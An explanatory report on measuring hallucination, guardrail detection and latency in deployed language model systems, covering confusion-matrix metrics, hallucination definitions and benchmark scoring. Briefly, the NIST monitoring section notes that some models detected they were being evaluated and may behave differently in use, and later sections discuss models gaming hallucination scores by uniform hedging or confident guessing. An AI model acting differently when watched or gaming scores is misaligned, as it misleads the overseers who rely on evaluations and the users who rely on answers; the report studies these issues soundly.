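# Measuring Hallucination, Harmful-Content Detection and Latency in Deployed Language Model Systems

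## The parts of a deployed system and the basic measures

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies usually build it into a larger product, such as a customer-service assistant that also searches the company's documents and screens both users' messages and the replies. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it.

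The operator of a deployed language model system needs to know how often it hallucinates, how well it stops harmful text and how long users wait, which is called latency. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was told to use. For example, a shop's assistant might invent a refund policy. Each of the three has its own metrics, but most measures of error are based on a few simple counts. A figure is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the system it describes.

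### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "Can I return headphones after opening the box?" The message first goes to an input check, a program that screens it before the model receives it. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for a software library that adds such checks, the input check can allow the message, alter it (for example, by masking a card number) or reject it.

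A search program then looks through the shop's documents for passages about returns and adds the best matches to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Operators can also add a check here to remove unsuitable passages.

The model now receives the operator's standing instructions, the passages and the question, and writes an answer. It works in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Many products stream the answer, meaning they display each token as soon as the model produces it.

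An output check can allow, alter or reject the answer before it reaches the customer. The check may be a guard model, which is a classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content, or a detector, which flags suspected hallucinations, such as a 60-day return period that appears nowhere in the shop's policy. If the answer is streamed, the customer may read half of it before the check has received all of it. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA, notes that the system may therefore have to hold back generated text, whereas an input check can often run alongside the model.

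Few products need every part, and some screen only the input or only the output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output checks as the most common. It also lists checks on the course of a conversation and on tool calls, which the model uses to trigger actions such as issuing a refund.

### Testing the model, a check or the whole system

To test the model, an evaluator sends it questions directly, without filters, and counts the wrong or harmful answers. Most public leaderboards rank models on tests of this kind. Singapore AISI warns that a high rank does not guarantee that a product will work, because the same model may fail once a company adds its own data, retrieval and filters.

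An evaluator can test a check without any answers from the model, by running the check on messages that people have already labelled and comparing its verdicts with the labels. In OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, each line of the test file holds a text and the verdict that each check should return, and OpenAI recommends evaluating one stage of the pipeline at a time. The results cover only the texts in the file. For example, Artificial Analysis ran its guard models on 7,232 prompts and left the assistant's response empty, so its scores measure how well the models recognise harmful requests, but not harmful answers.

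A check's score is easy to misread as a score for the whole product. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, and the best one caught 83.97% of the harmful content. A product using that guard would not necessarily give harmful answers to the other 16% or so, because the model behind the guard may refuse.

Testing the whole system means sending requests through every part by the route users take and counting what comes out. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the company's version of the NVIDIA library, in which one address runs the checks on a message without generating an answer, and another takes the message through input checks, the model and output checks in turn. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grades the safety of AI products, likewise lists "bare models" separately from "AI systems" with filters and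 moderation.

Testing each part separately does not show how well the whole system works. Suppose that, out of 50 harmful requests, the model on its own gives a harmful answer to 10 and the input check on its own misses 10. Users will receive harmful answers only to requests that are in both groups. If the two kinds of error are independent, that will be 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 requests on average. It will be all 10 if the same cleverly disguised requests get past both the check and the model, and none if the two groups do not overlap.

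The parts also change one another's behaviour. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, which it classed as safe, could produce unsafe text when given safe documents. The cause is disputed, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) re-examines the finding under four retrieval conditions to separate the effect of unsafe information in the documents from that of a change of context. Added text can also affect checks. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding five retrieved documents to harmless queries reversed the input checks' verdicts in about 14% of cases. Most of these reversals were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe", but the paper suggests that harmless encyclopedia text may shift verdicts towards "safe" in general, which would make the checks miss harmful requests too.

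A test of the whole system has the opposite weakness, since it does not locate a fault and can even conceal one. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an application that answers correctly although its search returned irrelevant documents. The shop's assistant might have learned a common return period in training and pass every test until the shop changes its policy. IMDA therefore recommends testing the parts as well, either in isolation or by switching them off one at a time and checking how the system's results change.

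Delay also depends on where it is measured. According to *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, the same chat traffic can be used to measure the model engine alone, the gateway in front of it or the complete system, and the resulting figures are not comparable.

### Four outcomes and the measures drawn from them

Engineering cannot remove every error from a check on truth. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, where a model could output any string, an exact check exists only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a given output is in the set. Idealised policies that judge outputs by their truth do not meet this condition, so no check can enforce them exactly, even if the check is another language model. An evaluation therefore has to count both the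 forbidden outputs that a check allows and the acceptable outputs that it blocks.

In an invented example, human reviewers have labelled 1,000 messages to the shop's assistant, 50 as harmful and 950 as acceptable. The input check gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above 0.5, a cut-off called the threshold.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives (TP) | 38 false positives (FP) | 78 |
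| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 912 true negatives (TN) | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means flagged, much as a positive test in medicine points to a disease. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* sets out the same four cells for patients and diagnostic tests. For a hallucination detector, the columns would read "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". All the usual measures are calculated from these four cells.

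| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of all messages that are harmful | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | share of harmful messages that the check flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Specificity | share of acceptable messages left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) = 912 / 950 = 96% |
| False positive rate | share of acceptable messages that the check flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 38 / 950 = 4% |
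| Precision | share of flagged messages that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 78 = 51.3% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 128 = 62.5% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / 1,000 = 95.2% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a check that flagged nothing would be right about all 950 acceptable messages and score 95%. Google's machine learning course advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

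The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms but give very different impressions. The check flags only 4% of acceptable messages, but nearly half of the messages it flags are acceptable, because acceptable messages outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. Precision falls further as harmful messages become rarer, even if the check does not change.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low when either is low. A check that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 52.5%, but F1 would be 9.5%. F1 does not include true negatives, so it cannot replace specificity for an operator who wants to know how many legitimate customers the check turns away.

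### Moving the threshold

The operator can change most of these figures by adjusting the threshold, without changing the check itself. A lower threshold flags more messages of both kinds. For the same 1,000 messages, three thresholds might give the following results.

| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 152 | 94% | 84% | 23.6% | 37.8% |
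| 0.5 | 10 | 38 | 80% | 96% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 98.9% | 75% | 66.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 7 more harmful messages but raises 114 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and recall for clinical tools and child safety. F1 doesn't help with this choice because it doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. It is highest at a threshold of 0.8, where the check misses 20 of the 50 harmful messages.

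Evaluators can compare two checks without fixing a threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate and the vertical axis shows recall, with one point for every possible threshold. The shop's check passes through (1.1%, 60%), (4%, 80%) and (16%, 94%). Every curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the check flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect check would reach the top left corner, and random guessing yields the diagonal.

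The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the drawing into one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The reason is visible if one draws the curve step by step while lowering the threshold. Each harmful message that the threshold passes lifts the curve by 1/50, and each acceptable message moves it to the right by 1/950. The whole square thus consists of 50 × 950 = 47,500 small rectangles, one for each pair of a harmful and an acceptable message, and a rectangle lies under the curve exactly when the harmful message of the pair has the higher score. Ties count as one half, as in the formula that *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* gives:

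AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The three thresholds in the table divide the messages into four bands, which is enough for a rough calculation if messages in the same band count as tied.

| Score | Harmful | Acceptable | Pairs in the right order, ties as ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 30 × (940 + 5) = 28,350 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10 | 28 | 10 × (912 + 14) = 9,260 |
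| 0.3 to 0.5 | 7 | 114 | 7 × (798 + 57) = 5,985 |
| up to 0.3 | 3 | 798 | 3 × (0 + 399) = 1,197 |

The sum is 44,792 out of 47,500 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.943. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the AUC is equivalent to an older statistic based on ranks.

AUC can make a check look better than it is in practice, and an AUC of 0.943 does not mean that the check is right 94% of the time. In this example, about 86% of the area under the curve lies at false positive rates above 16%, where the check would flag more than 152 of every 950 acceptable messages. Few operators would run it there. Google's *Classification* recommends AUC for comparing models only when the data are roughly balanced between the two classes. For rare harms, recall at a false positive rate acceptable to the operator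 is usually more informative.

### Benchmarks and monitoring

All the figures so far require messages with known labels. A benchmark supplies these in advance. It is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers normally run it before release. IMDA compares it to an exam, with a question paper, a marking scheme and an examiner. Because the items stay the same, a developer can compare two versions of a product fairly.

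Rare failures take many prompts to find. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. If detection means seeing at least one failure, that estimate is far too low, because 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing one. Reaching 99.99% confidence requires around 92,000.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" for any measurement made after a system enters at least partial operation, from checking that its answers remain good to checking that the service remains steady. Tests before release are not enough, according to the report, partly because the same input can produce different outputs and real users behave in ways that test authors did not foresee. Some models have also detected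 that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

Live traffic, however, has no labels. If the 1,000 messages had come from real customers, the shop could work out the precision of its check in an afternoon by reviewing the 78 flagged ones. Recall is much harder to measure because the 10 missed messages are among the 922 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 100 unflagged messages would contain only about one of them. Reading customers' messages also raises privacy concerns. Participants in NIST's workshops named privacy as an obstacle, along with the lack of agreed standards, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

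## What counts as a hallucination

An evaluator needs something to compare an output with before labelling it a hallucination, and researchers disagree about what that should be. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

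### The source, the world and the training data

The oldest standard for hallucination is whether a model's output agrees with its source text. According to Liu and colleagues, the term first appeared in work on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the original text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition for summaries, counting any span of words that the article does not support, even if it is true. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard wording, "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the source and "factuality"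 to mean agreement with the world.

Once models began to answer from memory, with no document to check against, many researchers started checking answers against real-world facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, study factual errors and count them as hallucinations only if the model states them without suitable qualification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, list factual errors as one type of hallucination, alongside departures from the user's instructions and logical errors.

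*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a falsehood that the model learned in training is a factuality error but not a hallucination. The paper objects to using real-world facts as the standard because facts change and people dispute some of them.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute. Their benchmark generates 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, which makes it hard for a model to memorise the test. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 45% of the questions it attempted. Llama-3.1-405B gave wrong answers to 27% of those it attempted, but it declined to answer 57% of all the questions. A second test asks for long answers, and a third asks about things that do not exist, such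 as an animal with an invented Latin name. Llama-3.1-405B treated the invented things as real in 7% of cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 86%.

Substituting Wikipedia for the training data brings HalluLens close to an ordinary test of factuality. A claim that a model learned from another website counts as a hallucination if Wikipedia does not confirm it. Human checkers found that 5% of the claims in the long answers could not be verified with Wikipedia.

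Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions need the same three things: a reference that settles what is true, a statement of what the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. For the online shop's assistant, the reference might be the current return policy, the model might see the passages the search retrieved, and the policy would override anything the model remembers. The benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this scheme in artificial environments such as chess, where a program can determine whether a claim about the board is true. No complete reference exists for open questions about the world, so Liu and colleagues recommend a limited one with a fixed version, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia.

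### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define the two types differently. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, classifies contradictions of the training data as intrinsic, while HalluLens classifies them as extrinsic.

| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misrepresents material in the document | adds material that readers cannot infer from the document |
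| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | the source neither supports nor contradicts it; may be true |
| *Text Generation* | contradicts the input or the training data | the source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | contradicts the input or lacks support in it | is inconsistent with the training data |
| Yona and colleagues | contradicts the source | is false about the real world |

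Suppose the shop's assistant summarises the return policy and adds, correctly, that the shop opened in 1998, a date the policy does not mention. Ji and colleagues would call the addition an extrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues would call it an intrinsic one, and Yona and colleagues would call it neither. Two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure different things.

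### Seven hard cases

The three standards agree on most obvious fabrications but differ on less obvious cases. The last column of the table follows HalluLens's extrinsic category, except for the correct guess. Its classification comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which also defines hallucination relative to training data.

| Case | Standard: the world | Standard: the source | Standard: the training data |
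|---|---|---|---|
| True statement absent from the source | no | yes | no, if the training data support it |
| Faithful summary of a source that is wrong | yes | no | no, because the input supports it |
| Correct guess | no | yes, if there is a source and it is silent | yes, if nothing in the data supports it |
| Hedged falsehood | disputed | yes, if the source does not support it | yes, if it still offers an answer |
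| Outdated fact | yes | only if the source is more recent | no |
| Omission that misleads | no | no | no |
| Failed calculation | yes, unless reasoning errors are set apart | yes, if the figures come from the source | unclear, as the exact sum may appear nowhere in the data |

Maynez and colleagues call a true statement absent from the source a "factual hallucination" and accept it if it improves the summary. In their example, a model summarizing an article about an election correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not give. The benchmark FaithBench has a separate "benign" category for harmless additions. However, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' sample were wrong, so an unsupported statement was usually false. This may be less true for newer models with more factual knowledge. Even in 2020, the models with the most pretraining had the highest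 share of true additions.

Li and colleagues call it a "procedural hallucination" when a model reaches a true statement by luck or faulty reasoning. These cases are hard to catch because any test that compares answers with a key, including HalluLens's short questions, marks a lucky guess as correct.

Researchers disagree most about hedged falsehoods, such as "I'm not sure, but I think you have 60 days" when the policy allows 30. Yona and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the wording warns the customer to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, but found that only 35% of 91 conference papers on hallucination defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own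 work had done so.

If hedged errors don't count as hallucinations, a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues accept that uniform hedging tells the user nothing, and they require each hedge to match the model's actual uncertainty about that answer. Liu and colleagues would not judge "probably 60 days", but they would judge a definite claim such as "70% likely". Under HalluLens's grading instructions, a response is a refusal only if it offers no answer, so a hedged wrong answer counts against the model. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and 8 of those are suitably hedged, the hallucination rate is 20% when hedged errors count and 12% when they don't.

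The training data are a poor standard for a finished product because they can be outdated. A model that gives a customer last year's return period after the policy has changed misinforms the customer, even if it faithfully reproduces what it learned. Knowing that the model did so may still be useful to a developer.

None of the three standards covers misleading omissions. If the policy accepts only unopened headphones, the answer "You can return headphones within 30 days" leaves out the condition that matters most to someone who has opened the box. Maynez and colleagues look for unsupported words, and this answer has none. Liu and colleagues assess the claims an output expresses, so a grader could catch the omission only by treating "opening the box makes no difference" as part of the answer. Operators who worry about omissions need a separate measure of completeness.

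Finally, suppose the headphones cost $80, the shop keeps 25%, and the assistant promises a refund of $65 instead of $60. Li and colleagues would include this under errors of logic, while Yona and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from their study. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a mistaken picture of the world, not a bad plan or a neglected instruction. But their formal test counts any output that contains a false claim, so it would include the $65 promise whatever caused the error.

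### Response, sentence or claim

Evaluators who agree on every label can still report very different hallucination rates if they count different things. Suppose a model gives ten responses of twenty claims each, and five contain one false claim each. The hallucination rate is 5 / 10 = 50% by response and 5 / 200 = 2.5% by claim. If each sentence holds two claims, the rate by sentence is 5 / 100 = 5%.

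Hallucination is measured by statement, by response and by sentence. According to Bang and colleagues, the HaluEval 2.0 benchmark reports both the share of false statements in each response and the share of responses with at least one false statement, while ANAH 2.0 counts sentences.

The rate by response shows how many users received something false, which matters most where one error can do harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine. It also penalises long answers. If each claim has an independent 2.5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 12% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 40% chance. The rate by claim allows a fairer comparison between models that give short answers and models that give long ones, but it does not show how the errors are spread. If all five false claims were in a single answer, the rate by claim would still be 2.5%, while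 the rate by response would fall to 10%.

Counting claims also requires a rule for dividing text into them. Bang and colleagues split a sentence about the Japanese empress's flag into two claims, one about its chrysanthemum design and one about its white background. A grader who divided each answer into ten broader claims instead of twenty would double the rate in the example to 5% without finding more errors.

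The hallucination rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one answer has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has 1 out of 98. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 2%, but averaging the two answers' rates gives 25.5%.

### Sorting errors by cause

A developer cannot tell from a hallucination rate what to repair. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose classifying hallucinations by the stage at which the model fails. Their benchmark has 9,448 items, each meant to test one kind of failure.

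| Failure | Definition | Examples of test material | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | the model never stored the necessary information | recent news, private information, invented entities | 2,078 |
| Wrong knowledge | the model stored incorrect or outdated information | common misconceptions, people with the same name | 1,933 |
| Reasoning error | the model has the facts but combines them wrongly | mathematics, programming, summaries | 2,995 |
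| Instruction error | the model knows and reasons correctly but breaks an explicit constraint | word limits, required formats or languages | 2,442 |

The fix for the wrong refund depends on its cause. If the assistant has never seen the return policy, the shop should supply it. If the assistant relies on an old policy from its training, the shop needs to make the current document take precedence. If the assistant subtracts incorrectly, the shop should give it a calculator. If it answers in the wrong currency despite clear instructions, the shop should add a format check.

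Wu and colleagues tested 24 models, and their results show that a single score can hide differences between types of error. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly the same average error rate, 13.9% and 14.3%. But Claude had a lower error rate on missing knowledge (6.4% against 12.8%), and Gemini had lower error rates on instructions (10.9% against 15.8%) and reasoning (17.2% against 19.7%). Across all the models, the ranking for wrong knowledge correlated at 0.68 with the ranking for reasoning but only 0.26 with the ranking for instructions.

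Training that reduces one type of error can also increase others. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked mathematics problems, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate for wrong knowledge rose from 43% to 67% and its rate for instruction errors rose from 35% to 62%. They tested one small model with one narrow set of training problems, so other kinds of reasoning training may do less harm.

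PRISM's "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's score, which makes it much broader than the definitions above. A reply that exceeds a word limit raises the rate even if every word is true, and so does a summary that a grader marks four out of five for any reason. Liu and colleagues would not call an ignored instruction a hallucination. The four separate rates are more useful than their average, if readers treat them as failure rates on four kinds of task.

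The categories also describe the test items, and may not match the reason a particular model failed. A model that gets a reasoning item wrong may have lacked a fact. Kim and colleagues check this more directly by asking the same model the same question in about ten wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model has the knowledge but applies it unreliably, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". When they re-evaluated 14 methods, attempts to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained hard to correct even with outside information.

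One weakness of this check is that ten attempts at a question with only two or three plausible answers will often include a lucky guess. It also labels the question rather than the particular reply. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a reworded question correctly, Kim and colleagues class this as a semantic illusion, a type of hallucination, although the first reply contained nothing false.

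## Scoring answers from memory when the model may decline

A reply of "I don't know" contains nothing false, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Any test that lets a model decline needs a score for that reply, and that score can determine which of two models ranks higher. The simplest tests use short questions with one agreed answer, such as a date or a name, and give the model no documents or search tool. Each response is right, wrong or an abstention, and evaluators combine the three counts in several ways.

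### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Model B gets 48 right and 2 wrong, and declines 50.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 79% | 48% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | wrong / all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate over attempts | wrong / (right + wrong) | 12 / 91 = 13.2% | 2 / 50 = 4% |
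| Hallucination rate over non-correct responses | wrong / (wrong + declined) | 12 / 21 = 57.1% | 2 / 52 = 3.8% |
| Net score | percentage right − percentage wrong | 67 | 46 |

A has higher accuracy and a higher net score, while B has lower hallucination rates on all three measures. The rate over all questions shows how often users receive a false answer. The rate over attempts shows how often the model is wrong when it answers. The rate over non-correct responses shows how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to get right. A reader who sees "57%" without its denominator might conclude that A is wrong more than half the time, when it is wrong on about one question in eight.

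The two models resemble real ones. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. It listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4% over non-correct responses. Model B has the same rate, but its counts are illustrative.

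In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer instead subtracts L points, A scores 79 − 12L and B scores 48 − 2L. The scores are equal at L = 3.1, and B scores higher when L is larger. At L = 5, for example, A scores 19 and B scores 38. The right value of L depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given product, so no single ranking of the two models is correct for every product.

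Two models can also have almost the same net score and behave very differently. On an earlier version of the same test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a net score of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% over non-correct responses, while Astra had 63% and 51%. Astra therefore gave more right answers than Argon but also more than twice as many wrong ones, about 19 per 100 questions compared with 7 or 8.

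### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark used for these figures. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

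The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, and add that admitting it does not know is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response stating that the model does not know the answer counts as not attempted.

With *c* correct, *p* partial, *i* incorrect and *a* abstaining responses, the published formulas are:

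Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Partial answers therefore lower accuracy and add to the denominator of the hallucination rate, but they do not count as errors. About 9 in 100 of Claude Fable 5.2's responses were neither right nor wrong, and some of these may have been partial answers rather than abstentions.

Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49, a difference that accuracy does not measure. GPT-5's two percentages add up to 120%, so it would be a mistake to read them as shares of the same total. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36%.

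A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but answered 16% of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit products with search, where a model that declines to answer can pass the question to a tool.

A program that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues point out that no model came close to doing this, as the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

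Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revision, v1.1, with 3,000 questions in October. According to the company's methodology, the revision removed the 600 questions that the company had published and those that most models could already answer, corrected others and added new ones. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions. For example, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions in September and 4% on the new ones in December, but the change in the test could account for the whole difference.

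Publishing some of the questions lets outsiders check the test, but developers might then train on them. So far this does not seem to have distorted the results. Artificial Analysis found that when v1.1 appeared, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

The score may also reflect more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the system sent 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system's score was a record at the time because of its high accuracy, not a low hallucination rate.

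### Why the hallucination rate can rise as a model learns

Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate over non-correct responses, even if it gives no additional wrong answers, because questions it now answers correctly leave the denominator. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If a new version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one declined, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or about 67%.

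| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong / all | Wrong / attempts | Wrong / non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Learns 20 answers it used to decline | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| Learns 8 it got wrong and 12 it declined | 70 | 12 | 18 | 12% | 14.6% | 40% |
| Learns 20 it used to get wrong | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In general, the rate rises if the share of newly learned answers that were previously errors is lower than the old rate, which is 40% here. In the second row, a user is no more likely to receive a false answer than before, and an answer is more likely to be right, but the published rate is 27 points higher.

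The two models' rates are also calculated over different sets of questions. Model A's 57% is a share of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly, while model B's 4% is a share of 52. Questions that a more knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are probably harder on average, and may be more likely to have a plausible wrong answer.

A real rise can have both causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 7 points on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the rise to the new model answering more often when it is uncertain. If we assume for illustration that Opus 4.8 answered half the questions correctly, the figures imply that accuracy rose to about 59% and that wrong answers rose from 18 to about 20 per 100 questions. The extra guessing would then be real,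 but much smaller than the 14-point rise suggests.

This can lower a model's score on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, when the model learns more answers. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "one minus the hallucination rate" a weight of 5%, and does not use the net score. Model A therefore earns 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 42.9 = 10.0 points from these two measures. If A learned the answers to all 9 questions it now declines and changed in no other way, its accuracy would rise to 88%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100% because all its remaining responses would be wrong. It would then earn 0.10 × 88 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.8 points, even though its net score would rise from 67 to 76. Real models seldom learn only what they used to decline, so such a clear reversal is unlikely, but the net score and the rate over all questions avoid the problem.

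### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Tests of knowledge still usually report accuracy as their main score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this practice helps hallucination persist. The argument starts with what happens before a model is evaluated.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but false ones. The classifier labels an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false outputs. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mixture of valid outputs and random false ones,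 and prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces outputs above the cut-off and how often those outputs occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining should keep it small. The ratio |V| / |E| is also small for facts such as birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. If the data doesn't help distinguish a person's real birthday from a false one, the classifier will make many errors, and so will the model.

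By a second theorem, the hallucination rate after pretraining on arbitrary, patternless facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the exact bound is lower by about one percentage point plus δ. Capitals of countries appear many times, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum on their error rate, and models rarely get them wrong.

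None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained model should be. Developers also have methods that reduce hallucination after pretraining. This leaves the question of why models still guess so much.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nearly all give wrong answers and abstentions the same score, zero. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an abstention may still score lower than a false answer, because a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

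If errors and abstentions both earn zero, guessing always scores better on average than declining, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

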